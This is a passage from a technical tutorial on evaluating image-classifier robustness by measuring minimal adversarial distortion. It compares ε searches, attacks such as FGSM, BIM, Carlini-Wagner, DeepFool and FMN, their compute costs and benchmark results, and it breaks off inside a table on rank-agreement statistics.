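The distance to record is the measured distortion of the fooling image, which can be well below ε. If BIM takes steps of 0.01 and fools the classifier after four of them, no pixel has moved by more than 0.04, even if ε was 0.3. Marro and Lombardi modified five attacks, including FGSM and BIM, to return the fooling image closest to the original.

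### What each trial costs

FGSM computes its gradient at the original image, so the step direction does not depend on ε. The whole search therefore needs only one gradient, and each trial adds only a forward pass. The UG100 schedule needs one backward pass and about 50 forward passes. An evaluator can run the 30 decaying budgets as a single batch, but the 20 bisection steps have to run one after another because each midpoint depends on the previous result.

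Library code usually recomputes the gradient on every call. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 attack implementations and searched over ε for those that require it as an input. With that search, FGSM used about 40 forward and 20 backward passes per image.

BIM has to start again at every ε, because changing ε changes the clipping, and usually the step size, and so changes the path BIM takes. Ten steps at each of 20 budgets take 200 gradients. Marro and Lombardi's lighter setting used 200 steps, so a full search could take 10,000 gradients per image, which is no longer a small computation.

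If the step size α is fixed, the total travel αT also limits the distances the search can find. Marro and Lombardi's heavier CIFAR-10 setting took 5,000 steps of 0.00001, so it could not find distances above 0.05. Scaling α with ε avoids this limit. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compares 18 ImageNet models this way, using α = ε/T and a binary search over ε.

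The two-pixel example from the previous section, with margin $1 - u - 0.2v + 2uv$, shows how much the scaling matters. FGSM fails there at every ε, so searching over ε cannot help. BIM with four steps of ε/2 succeeds at ε = 1, fails at 0.5, succeeds at 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and fails at 0.531. Three more trials bring the smallest success down to 0.535, the true ℓ∞ distance to three decimals. With five steps of ε/5, the same search gives 0.617, which is 15% too high. The search has converged in both cases, but the second attack takes one step in the wrong direction and has no extra steps to make up for it.

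### When a larger budget fails

Bisection relies on success being monotone in ε, meaning that an attack that works at one ε also works at every larger one. A perfect attack has this property because a larger ε ball contains the smaller one. FGSM lacks it because it always takes the full step and can overshoot a region where the classifier errs.

Suppose the margin after an FGSM step of size $t$ is

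$$m(t) = 1 - 5t + 5t^2 .$$

The margin reaches zero at $t = (5 \pm \sqrt{5})/10$, so the classifier errs only for $t$ between about 0.276 and 0.724. A bisection that first tests ε = 1 finds a margin of 1, the same as for the original image, and reports failure. Starting at 0.5 would have worked, but only by luck.

Bisection can also return a wrong distance without any sign of error. If FGSM succeeds for ε between 0.10 and 0.15 and again from 0.5 upwards, a bisection between 0 and 1 finds that the attack succeeds at 0.5 and fails at 0.25, then converges to 0.5, which is five times the smallest ε that works.

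Su and colleagues found a clear case of non-monotone success on real networks. When they used FGSM to push ImageNet photographs towards randomly chosen classes, it succeeded in fewer than 3% of cases at every setting, and increasing ε lowered the success rate further. Their untargeted FGSM attacks did not show this decline, so the problem is probably worst for targeted attacks.

The remedy is to try values across the whole range before bisecting. On the curved margin above, different searches give these results:

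| Search | Trials | Distance found |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection, starting at ε = 1 | 1 | none |
| Even grid, spacing 0.1 | 3 | 0.300 |
| Even grid, spacing 0.001 | 277 | 0.277 |
| Doubling from 1/255, then bisection | 10 | 0.314 |
| Shrinking by 0.75 for 30 steps, then 20 bisections | 50 | 0.276 |

A search over evenly spaced budgets can start at the smallest and stop at the first success. It cannot miss an interval of successful budgets wider than the spacing, but its relative precision is poor for fragile images, whose distances are small. With a spacing of 0.001, true distances of 0.0011 and 0.0019 both come out as 0.002.

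A decaying search has the same relative precision at every scale. Within its range, it will find any interval whose upper end is at least 4/3 of its lower end, but it can step over a narrower one. It has to continue after a failure. In the example it fails at 1 and 0.75 and first succeeds at 0.5625, so stopping at the first failure would do no better than bisection. FGSM trials take little compute, so an evaluator can combine a decaying series with a grid and bisect below the smallest success.

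Cinà and colleagues used the doubling search. For ℓ∞ attacks, it starts at ε = 1/255 and doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success until it has both a failure and a success. It uses the rest of its ten trials for bisection. In the example, it needs eight trials to reach its first success at 128/255, which leaves two for refinement and an error of 14%. For an image with a distance of 3/255, seven trials would be left. The search therefore adds more error for robust images than for fragile ones, which can affect a ranking.

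A limit on computation can also end the search early. Cinà and colleagues allowed 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest distortions any attack found, with 100% as a perfect score. For ℓ1 distortion on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while one library's version scored about 26%. The library's version restarted five times at each ε instead of once, so it ran out of passes before trying the smaller values of ε.

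The search also needs to include small enough values of ε. Zhang and colleagues ran BIM at a set of ε values and kept the smallest distortion for each image. On CIFAR-10, BIM found an adversarial example for every image, but none within an ℓ2 distortion of 0.7, which corresponds to changing every pixel value by about 3/255. The average distortion was 3.54, or about 16/255 per value, and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 100 hardly changed it. An ℓ2 version of PGD succeeded within 0.7 on 76% of the images. PGD has an advantage here because distortion is measured in ℓ2, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. More likely, the smallest ε was too large, or BIM's fixed step of 0.08 was too coarse for small budgets.

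### What attack libraries do

Some libraries run the search themselves. *Foolbox* (2017) introduced a Python library in which every attack tuned its own settings to find the smallest change. According to *Gradient-based attacks*, a documentation page for an older version of Foolbox, FGSM tries up to 1,000 values of ε between 0 and 1 in increasing order and stops at the first error. BIM instead runs a binary search, with 20 steps by default, that changes ε and α together and keeps their ratio constant. FGSM's default search is therefore fairly safe from non-monotone success, unlike BIM's.

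Foolbox's developer guide, *Adding Adversarial Attacks*, describes an interface that takes a list of ε values. It returns the raw result for each ε, a copy clipped to that ε, and a table of true/false flags with one row per ε and one column per image. An image's distance is the smallest ε whose flag is true, or the measured distortion of the clipped image at that ε. The flags are needed because some clipped images may not change the predicted class, as *Foolbox Attacks*, the documentation for a wrapper around the library, points out. In Captum, a PyTorch library for interpreting models, the attack call takes a single ε and returns only the altered image, so the evaluator has to classify the image and write the search.

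An attack can search separately for each image in a batch only if it accepts a different ε for each one. Of the six libraries that Cinà and colleagues tested, only AdvLib supported this for fixed-budget attacks. With the others, an evaluator can run the whole batch at each ε in a shared list and record the smallest ε that succeeds for each image, as Zhang and colleagues did. This works well for a grid or a decaying series, but not for bisection, which needs a different midpoint for each image.

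### One distance per image or one for the dataset

Some evaluators skip the search for each image and choose one ε for the whole dataset. For example, when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared FGSM with DeepFool, they used the smallest ε at which FGSM made the network misclassify 90% of the data. They did not require 100% because FGSM could not reach it on some datasets, even with a very large ε. At ε = 1, FGSM has already pushed every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to 0 or 1, so if the network still classifies the image correctly, a larger ε will not change the result.

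The DeepFool paper reports the ℓ2 length of the change divided by that of the image, averaged over images. For one CIFAR-10 network, this was 0.023 with DeepFool and 0.12 with FGSM, about five times as large. The comparison overstates FGSM's inaccuracy, because the DeepFool figure averages a separate distance for each image, while the FGSM figure uses a single ε large enough to fool 90% of them. Even a perfect attack would look worse if measured with a single ε. If distances to the boundary were exponentially distributed, the distance needed to fool 90% of images would be 2.3 times the mean.

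The common ε also depends on clean accuracy if the 90% includes images that the network misclassified before the attack, as the wording suggests. CaffeNet, one of the ImageNet models in the comparison, had a test error of 42.6%. FGSM would therefore have to fool only about 83% of the images that CaffeNet classified correctly, compared with almost 90% for a network that makes hardly any errors.

Measuring a separate distance for each image makes it possible to rank both images and models, whereas a single ε shared by all images can rank only models. Sorting the distances gives the ε needed to fool the model on 50%, 90% or any other share of the images. Individual distances also correctly handle attacks that succeed at a small ε but fail at a larger one. If FGSM fools the model on an image at ε = 0.3 but not at ε = 1, the model is still not robust on that image at a budget of 1, because ε is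 an upper limit and an attacker may use less.

### Images the attack never fools

If the attack fails on an image at every ε tried, the image has no measured distance. The evaluator should record it as "above the largest ε tried", rank it as more robust than every image on which the attack succeeded, and report how many such images there are. The label means only that the attack failed, and the true boundary may be much closer than the largest ε.

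Many failures at unlimited ε indicate a problem with the attack, because an attacker who can change every pixel freely can always replace the image with one of something else. In the AttackBench comparison, FGSM with unlimited ε succeeded on 97.6% of CIFAR-10 images, while the best iterative attacks succeeded on 100%.

Dropping the failures biases the mean downwards, and the bias is usually largest for the most robust models. Suppose an attack on model A fools four images at distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 and fails on a fifth. On model B, it fools the first four at the same distances and the fifth at 0.10. Averaging only the successes gives 0.025 for A and 0.04 for B, so B looks more robust even though the attack fooled more images on B.

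The results of Zhang and colleagues contain a real case. They used DDN, an iterative attack that searches for small ℓ2 changes, on an ordinary MNIST network and on others trained to resist attacks. They averaged distortion over successes only:

| MNIST network | Fooled in 20 steps | Mean distortion | Fooled in 100 steps | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82% | 1.40 | 100% | 1.41 |
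| Trained on FGSM images | 51% | 1.28 | 100% | 1.60 |
| Trained on DDN images | 29% | 1.68 | 100% | 2.38 |
| Trained on images from the researchers' own attack | 36% | 1.65 | 100% | 2.81 |

After 20 steps, the network trained on FGSM images seems less robust than the ordinary one. After 100 steps, when there are no failures left to drop, it is clearly more robust. The last two networks also switch order. Zhang and colleagues also reported the share of images fooled within a distortion of 2. This measure ranked the first two networks correctly even at 20 steps, with 70% of images fooled for the ordinary network and 44% for the FGSM-trained one, because it keeps failures in the denominator.

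The median is also safe as long as the attack fools more than half of the images. An evaluator who wants a mean can cap the distances at some limit $\varepsilon_0$ and count every failure as $\varepsilon_0$. In the example with models A and B, a cap of 0.2 gives 0.06 for A and 0.04 for B, which is the right order. The capped mean equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, the quantity on which Cinà and colleagues base their score:

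$$\int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \text{share of images with } a(x) > \varepsilon \;\, d\varepsilon \;=\; \text{mean of } \min\big(a(x), \varepsilon_0\big),$$

where $a(x)$ is the distance the attack finds, and images that the model misclassifies without an attack count as zero. The choice of $\varepsilon_0$ affects the result, so it has to be the same for every model in a comparison.

Images that a model misclassifies without an attack need a separate label, since they are the opposite of failed attacks. Most evaluators leave them out, so each model's average covers a different set of images. To check whether this mattered, Su and colleagues repeated their comparison on the 327 of their 1,000 images that all 18 models classified correctly, and the results were consistent with the main ones.

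## Minimal-distortion attacks and what they cost to run

Minimal-distortion attacks look for a small change to the image as they run, so they need no separate search over ε. The main methods search differently, and attacking one image can take from a few dozen to several million gradient computations.

### Carlini-Wagner: a penalty and a search for its weight

Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the penalty approach of Szegedy and colleagues but replaced the cross-entropy loss with a difference of scores. Their ℓ2 attack aims at a chosen class $t$ and minimises

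$$\|d\|_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x+d) - f_t(x+d),\; 0\Big).$$

The second term is positive while any other class scores higher than $t$. Once none does, the term is zero and only the distance is left to minimise. Untargeted versions replace this term with the margin of the correct class. To keep pixel values valid, the attack writes each one as $(\tanh(w_i)+1)/2$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises over $w$.

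In a linear network, moving a distance $s$ straight towards the boundary gives an objective of $s^2 + c\,(\text{gap} - s\,\|g\|_2)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the gap between the two scores. The minimum is at $s = c\,\|g\|_2/2$, which reaches the boundary only if the constant $c$ is at least $2 \cdot \text{gap}/\|g\|_2^2$. In the whale example, $c$ must be at least 0.25 for "shark" (a gap of 2 and a gradient of length 4) and 0.06 for "turtle" (a gap of 3 and a gradient of length 10). Because the required $c$ depends on the image and the class, the attack has to search for it.

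In the linear case, any larger $c$ gives the same distance. In a real network, a large $c$ makes the first steps move quickly towards the target class regardless of distance, and the attack tends to end farther from the original input. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but became less effective. They use the smallest $c$ that works. The result was within 5% of the best for any $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

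The difference of scores also makes a single $c$ usable throughout the run. With one of the probability-based losses tested, the gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest fooling image, so a constant large enough to start the attack was hundreds of thousands of times too large near the boundary.

The full search tries 20 values of $c$ and runs 10,000 iterations of the optimiser Adam for each, so it takes 200,000 gradients per target class. Attacking all nine wrong classes of a ten-class network and keeping the closest result takes 1.8 million gradients. Much of this computation is a precaution, since Adam came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 iterations 92% of the time.

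The ℓ∞ version needs a different penalty. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient pushes down one pixel while others grow, and the optimiser swings back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ:

$$c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x+d) - f_t(x+d),\; 0\Big) + \sum_i \max(|d_i| - \tau,\; 0).$$

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack gets all changes below τ, τ shrinks by 10% and the attack resumes from its last solution. Reaching a distance of 0.01 takes 44 such rounds. Each round starts with a small $c$ and doubles it until the attack succeeds.

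Minimal-distortion attacks can change an image so little that rounding undoes the change. Stored images have whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, so Carlini and Wagner round the result and, if necessary, repair it by adjusting one pixel value at a time. FGSM at ε = 0.1 rarely has this problem because its changes are much larger than a rounding step. An evaluator who compares the two kinds of attack should therefore round both results or neither.

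### DeepFool: stepping to a linearised boundary

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, avoids the constant. It replaces every class score with its linear approximation at the current image. Under this approximation, the distance to each rival class's boundary is the score gap divided by the size of the gap's gradient, and DeepFool moves the image to the nearest boundary. The ℓ2 version steps along the gradient. The ℓ∞ version changes every pixel by the same amount, in the direction that closes the gap.

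If the real network still predicts the original class, DeepFool linearises again and takes another step. It enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to make sure that the image crosses the boundary, and stops as soon as the predicted class changes. With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding a zero of the margin.

Stopping at the first success makes DeepFool fast but can leave it far from the minimum. The two-pixel margin from the earlier sections, $1 - u - 0.2v + 2uv$, shows how. The ℓ∞ version, without the 2% stretch, takes these steps:

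| Iteration | Position (u, v) | Margin | Slopes in u and v | Step per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | −1, −0.2 | 0.833 |
| 1 | (0.833, 0.833) | 1.389 | 0.667, 1.467 | 0.651 |
| 2 | (0.182, 0.182) | 0.848 | −0.635, 0.165 | 1.060 |
| 3 | (1.242, −0.877) | −2.246 | | |

DeepFool fools this classifier with a distortion of 1.242, more than twice the true minimum of 0.535. Its last step goes far into the other class, and the method has no step that moves the image back towards the boundary. Bisecting the line between the original image and the final one reduces the distortion to 0.591 and needs only forward passes. This bisection is worth adding to any attack that stops at its first success.

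Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may not converge to the smallest perturbation. It also needs a gradient for every class at each iteration, which takes little computation with ten classes but a lot with ImageNet's 1,000, unless the attack is limited to the highest-scoring other classes.

### Letting the budget move during the attack

DDN (decoupling direction and norm) takes gradient steps like PGD but adjusts ε after each step. ε shrinks if the current image fools the network and grows if it doesn't, so one run performs both the attack and the search over ε. DDN always rescales the change to the image to have length exactly ε, which suits ℓ2 but works badly in other norms.

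Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to ℓ∞ and two other norms. Their method, FMN, starts from the original image and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the margin and its gradient at the current image.
2. If the attack has not fooled the network yet, set ε to the current distortion plus the margin divided by the size of the gradient. For ℓ∞, that size is the sum of the gradient's absolute values.
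3. If the attack has fooled the network before but the current image does not, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
4. If the current image fools the network, record it if it is the closest so far. Then set ε to the smaller of (1 − γ)ε and the best distortion found.
5. Take a step of size α that lowers the margin, move to the nearest point in the new ε ball, and clip to the valid pixel range.

FMN uses the same estimate as DeepFool (line 2), but as a limit on the change to the image, and it keeps refining after the first success. The image moves back and forth across the boundary by smaller amounts as γ and α shrink, and gradually moves along the boundary towards a point closer to the original. Each iteration computes one gradient. FMN can still end at a local minimum, and the user must choose the starting values of γ and α. HO-FMN, a later variant, automatically searches over FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size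 schedule for a given model, so its total compute includes the tuning runs.

Two other attacks stay close to the decision boundary and move along it. The Brendel-Bethge attack (BB) starts from an image that the network already places in another class and bisects between it and the original to find the boundary. It then repeatedly solves a small optimisation problem to find the best move along the boundary within a limited radius. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) linearises the boundary, as DeepFool does, but keeps correcting its position to get closer to the original image. Both attacks need few iterations, but each iteration takes a lot of computation. For example, FAB computes gradients for all the output classes.

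### Exact solvers

The attack in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear in any region where no unit switches on or off. Inside one such region, a solver can reliably find the closest fooling image in ℓ2 by solving a convex quadratic program. A network has far too many regions to search them all, so the attack searches a few hundred, choosing each new region near the best image found so far.

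Exact solvers have to account for all regions, and they save work by excluding many at once. Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method for linear programs. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, whose values may at first violate the ReLU function. It then corrects the violations one at a time, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when repeated corrections to a unit fail. Each call determines whether an adversarial example exists within a given ε, so finding the minimal distance requires bisection. Narrowing an interval of 0.1 to less than 0.001 takes seven calls. A good attack helps because the distance it finds gives the upper end of the interval.

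MIPVerify turns the whole problem into a mixed-integer program, which combines linear constraints with yes/no variables. Suppose a unit's input $z$ always lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. The program describes its output $a$ using a variable $s$ that is 0 or 1:

$$a \ge 0, \quad a \ge z, \quad a \le u\,s, \quad a \le z - l\,(1-s).$$

With $s = 1$ these constraints force $a = z$, and with $s = 0$ they force $a = 0$. The solver then minimises the distortion directly. Tight bounds $l$ and $u$ help a great deal, because they rule out a sign change in the inputs of more units, and those units need no yes/no variable. If time runs out, the solver can still return a lower bound on the distance and the best fooling image it has found.

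An evaluator cannot predict an exact solver's running time as a number of gradient computations. The time depends on how many units can switch on or off near the image, and it can differ enormously between two images on the same network.

### Counting gradients

Simple formulas give the compute needed for the gradient attacks. In these formulas, $T$ is the number of steps in one run, $S$ is the number of ε values in a search, $R$ is the number of constants in a Carlini-Wagner search, and $K$ is the number of classes. Each gradient takes one backward pass and usually one forward pass.

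| Attack | Gradients per image | Example settings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1, plus $S$ forward passes | 50 values of ε | 1 |
| BIM | $T \times S$ | 200 steps, 50 values of ε | 10,000 |
| DeepFool | $T \times K$ | 3 steps, 10 classes | 30 |
| Carlini-Wagner, full | $T \times R$ | 10,000 steps, 20 constants | 200,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner, light | $T \times R$ | 250 steps, 9 constants | 2,250 |
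| DDN or FMN | $T$ | 1,000 steps | 1,000 |
| FAB | $T \times (K-1)$ | 180 steps, 10 classes | 1,620 |

BIM takes little compute only if the search is coarse or the runs are short. The 10,000 gradients in the table are ten times as many as a long FMN run takes and more than four times as many as the light Carlini-Wagner setting that Pintor and colleagues used. Stopping each run at its first success reduces the total, but failed runs still use all 200 steps, and a bisection produces many failures close to the boundary.

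Published query counts use different units, so they can't be compared directly. Pintor and colleagues count each forward pass as one query, so 1,000 queries of FMN are 1,000 steps. Cinà and colleagues count both forward and backward passes, so their limit of 2,000 also allows about 1,000 steps.

### Measured times

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed three attacks in 2015. They ran the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests on a mid-2015 MacBook Pro without GPU acceleration, and the ImageNet tests on a GTX 750 Ti, a modest graphics card.

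| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | L-BFGS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20 ms | 110 ms | over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10 ms | 50 ms | over 2 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 50 ms | 220 ms | over 7 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 180 ms | 1,100 ms | over 50 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 50 ms | 510 ms | not reported |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 80 ms | 800 ms | not reported |

DeepFool took four to ten times as long as FGSM, and the L-BFGS attack took at least 140 times as long. The comparison favours FGSM because it used one ε for the whole dataset. Searching for a separate ε for each image would have added forward passes to FGSM and narrowed the gap with DeepFool.

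Carlini and Wagner declined to publish exact times because they had optimised some attacks for parallel hardware and not others. They estimated that their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but only 10 times slower than BIM with a search over ε. None of the attacks took more than a few minutes per image. The extra computation did not always produce smaller distortions. In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, BIM's average distance was slightly smaller than that of their own attack when they kept only the easiest target class.

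Croce and colleagues report the most extreme figures. They attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images on a network with about 375,000 units, using one GPU of unstated type and measuring distortion in ℓ2.

| Attack | Work per image | Time for 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | a few linearisations | under 1 minute |
| PGD | 10,000 random starts of 40 steps | about 18 hours for each ε |
| Carlini-Wagner | 40 constants, up to 100,000 steps each | 55 hours |
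| Linear-region attack | 3 starts, 400 regions each | 150 hours |

The PGD time covers one ε, whereas the other attacks return a distance that gives robust accuracy at every ε. The researchers tested five values of ε, which would take 90 hours with PGD at that rate, compared with 55 hours for Carlini-Wagner. The fixed-budget attack was therefore slower, although this version of PGD requires an unusual amount of computation. The researchers chose 10,000 starts because an earlier study had needed that many to break one defence.

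Croce and colleagues also ran Carlini-Wagner with 10,000 steps per constant instead of 100,000, and the attack was nearly as strong. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy measured with the shorter version was on average 0.45 percentage points above the lowest found by any attack, compared with 0.37 points for the longer version.

A long runtime does not guarantee a good answer either. On an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, robust accuracy at an ℓ2 distortion of 2 was 64.4% under the longer Carlini-Wagner attack, 53.6% under PGD with 10,000 starts, and 3.2% under the linear-region attack. Using Carlini-Wagner as the reference for judging a cheap attack on that network would have meant comparing two poor estimates.

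More recent attacks need far fewer steps. Pintor and colleagues measured how many queries each attack took to come within 10% of its own result after 1,000 queries. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks, with an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, they found:

| Norm | Attack | Time per query | Queries to within 10% | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Carlini-Wagner | 25.9 ms | 67 | 1.7 s |
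| ℓ2 | FAB | 84.3 ms | 18 | 1.5 s |
| ℓ2 | FMN | 24.9 ms | 28 | 0.7 s |
| ℓ2 | BB | 26.6 ms | 22 | 0.6 s |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 24.1 ms | 13 | 0.3 s |
| ℓ∞ | FAB | 84.6 ms | 50 | 4.2 s |
| ℓ∞ | BB | 61.3 ms | 20 | 1.2 s |
| ℓ∞ | FMN | 24.8 ms | 22 | 0.5 s |

These counts are somewhat optimistic. The paper's curves of distortion against queries use the best of several runs for each image, with different settings or starting points, so a single run may converge more slowly. Settings affect some attacks much more than others. When the researchers used the same settings for every image, the median ℓ∞ distance on this network rose from 0.032 to 0.034 with FMN and from 0.032 to 0.044 with BB.

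### The same budget for every attack

AttackBench, the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, enforces its limit of 2,000 passes by wrapping the network in code that counts them. At the limit, the wrapper returns zero gradients so that the attack stops progressing, and keeps the closest fooling image found so far. The researchers tested five CIFAR-10 models on the full test set and four ImageNet models on 5,000 images each.

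Their score, optimality, compares an attack with the closest result that any attack in the benchmark found for each image. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the largest of these best known distances on a model. Counting failures and larger distances as $\varepsilon_0$, write $\bar a$ for the attack's mean distance over the correctly classified images and $\bar a_{\text{best}}$ for the mean of the best known distances. Then

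$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\varepsilon_0 - \bar a}{\varepsilon_0 - \bar a_{\text{best}}}.$$

An attack can score high even when its distances are much larger than the best known ones. If $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.1 and the best known distances average 0.02, an attack that averages 0.03 scores 87.5%, although its average is 50% larger than the best known. The score is therefore better for ranking attacks than for judging how close any of them comes to the minimum.

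The table gives some of the ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10. Optimality and pass counts are averages over the five models, but each runtime is for a single model, apparently the one on which the attack ran longest.

| Attack | Optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 97.5% | 775 | 755 | 712 s |
| BIM (Foolbox) | 94.6% | 999 | 989 | 692 s |
| PDPGD | 90.8% | 992 | 992 | 285 s |
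| FGSM | 62.9% | 40 | 20 | 8 s |
| Carlini-Wagner | 62.5% | 1,321 | 640 | 2,314 s |
| DeepFool (Foolbox) | 46.8% | 129 | 128 | 64 s |

PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) is a minimal-distortion attack that adjusts the weight of its penalty as it runs. The runtimes come from V100 GPUs and are apparently for one batch of 128 images. For Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, the table shows the worst-performing library versions. The researchers had to shorten Carlini-Wagner to fit the limit, since its usual settings need far more passes.

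Two attacks designed for a fixed budget beat the minimal-distortion attacks here. In ℓ2 on the same models, DDN and Auto-PGD tied for first at 92.9%. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, FMN and BIM both scored about 98%. BIM with a sensible search therefore measures distance well, but to reach this quality it takes as much compute as the attacks it is supposed to replace.

The runtimes depend heavily on the code. AdvLib is the only library that can search for a whole batch at once. Its PGD made almost the same number of passes as Foolbox's BIM but took 282 seconds, while BIM took 692. When Cinà and colleagues ran one image at a time, both attacks took about 10 seconds.

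One of the five CIFAR-10 models had a defence that makes gradients misleading. On this model, FGSM reached an optimality of 51.8% in ℓ∞, while DeepFool and FAB scored below 1%. Both fooled the model on more than 90% of the images, but with changes so large that they were nearly useless as estimates of the minimal distortion. DeepFool and FAB rely on linear estimates of the boundary, which are very sensitive to bad gradients. FGSM was probably less affected because it takes only the sign of the gradient and leaves the size of the change to the search over ε. On the same model, the original Auto-PGD scored 93% and AdvLib's version 96%, but the versions in two other libraries reached only 76% and 56%.

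### Ensembles with a fixed number of queries

No attack in AttackBench found the closest image every time, which suggests running several and keeping the best result for each image. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) worked out how to divide a limited number of passes among attacks. They used seven minimal-distortion attacks, including FMN, DDN, PDPGD and a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts ε during the run as FMN does. They also ran targeted versions and, where the attack allows it, versions with random starts.

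A greedy procedure builds the ensemble by repeatedly giving more passes to whichever attack raises average optimality most per added pass. The researchers built ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images per model and an H100 GPU. The 4,000-pass ensemble for ℓ∞ uses 800 passes on FMN and the rest on the new Auto-PGD with two losses, mostly on random starts.

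On the 13 test models, average optimality rose with the budget as follows:

| Norm | 4,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 98.83% | 99.56% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.29% | 99.57% |

Tripling the computation therefore improved the ℓ∞ score by only 0.28 points. Scionis and colleagues also ranked all 30 models by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε. The three computation budgets gave the same ranking in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

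AutoAttack, the standard fixed-budget set of attacks, used between 192 and 6,691 passes per image at a single ε on the test models in ℓ∞. It needs more passes on robust models because it runs each attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. At AutoAttack's usual ε, the 12,000-pass ensemble was at least as strong on all 13 models in ℓ2 but on only 5 of 13 in ℓ∞. AutoAttack's average advantage in ℓ∞ was just 0.2 percentage points of robust accuracy, and the ensemble also measures robust accuracy across the whole range of ε instead of at one value.

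These scores, too, are relative to the pool. An optimality of 99.6% means the ensemble almost matched the combined results of all the attacks in the pool run at full length, but the true minimum distances could be smaller. All the attacks use gradients, so a defence that makes gradients misleading could defeat them all. The researchers state this limit and suggest adding attacks that don't use gradients.

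They also propose a way to use fewer passes when comparing a new model with an established one. If the new model's curve after 4,000 passes lies below the old model's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new model, since more passes can only lower its curve. This is sound as a comparison of estimates, but it does not prove that the old model is more robust, because a better attack could lower that model's curve too.

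### Where a substitute still saves time

There is now little reason to use BIM as a substitute for minimal-distortion attacks. The setting with 200 steps and 50 values of ε takes about 20,000 passes per image, which is enough for the 12,000-pass ensemble and several long FMN runs. An evaluator who already has BIM code can cut the search to ten trials of about 100 steps and get good distances in 2,000 passes, but DDN in ℓ2 or FMN in either norm takes no more passes and needs no separate search.

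FGSM still takes much less time than a full-length attack. If AttackBench's rates are per batch, attacking the whole CIFAR-10 test set on the slowest model would take about ten minutes with FGSM and six hours with a 2,000-pass attack such as AdvLib's PGD. Six hours is acceptable for one model, but 200 training checkpoints would take 50 days on one GPU, compared with a day and a half for FGSM.

An evaluator could also replace FGSM with a short run of a minimal-distortion attack. Running FMN for 26 steps takes 52 passes, the same number as FGSM with 50 trials. On three CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks, FMN came within 10% of its final ℓ∞ result in 14 to 22 queries. The short FMN run would be somewhat slower than FGSM because it uses more backward passes, which usually take longer than forward passes. FMN's step sizes also shrink on a schedule tied to the planned number of steps, so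 a run planned for 26 steps differs from the first 26 steps of a 1,000-step run. An evaluator should compare the short version with a long one on a sample of images before relying on it. If the results are close, FGSM's remaining advantages are that it is simpler and has no step sizes to tune.

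## How to compare two rankings of distortion

An evaluator checks a low-compute attack by running it and a stronger attack on the same images or models and comparing the two lists of distances. Several statistics summarise how well the lists agree, but they measure different kinds of agreement, and some stay high even when the order is badly wrong.

### Four measures of agreement

Let $a_i$ be the distance the cheap attack finds for item $i$ and $d_i$ the distance from the stronger attack, for $n$ images or $n$ models. Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

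$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(d_i - \bar d)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}}.$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variance in one list explained by a straight-line fit on the other. For a single line with an intercept, it equals $r^2$.

Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks instead of distances. If there are no ties and $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, then

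$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's tau looks at the items two at a time. It counts the pairs $C$ that both attacks put in the same order and the pairs $D$ that they put in opposite orders:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Without ties, the share of pairs that both attacks rank in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, which is 90% when $\tau = 0.8$.

Suppose five images have true distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 thousandths. Three imaginary attacks give these results:

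| Distances found | r | R² | rho | tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
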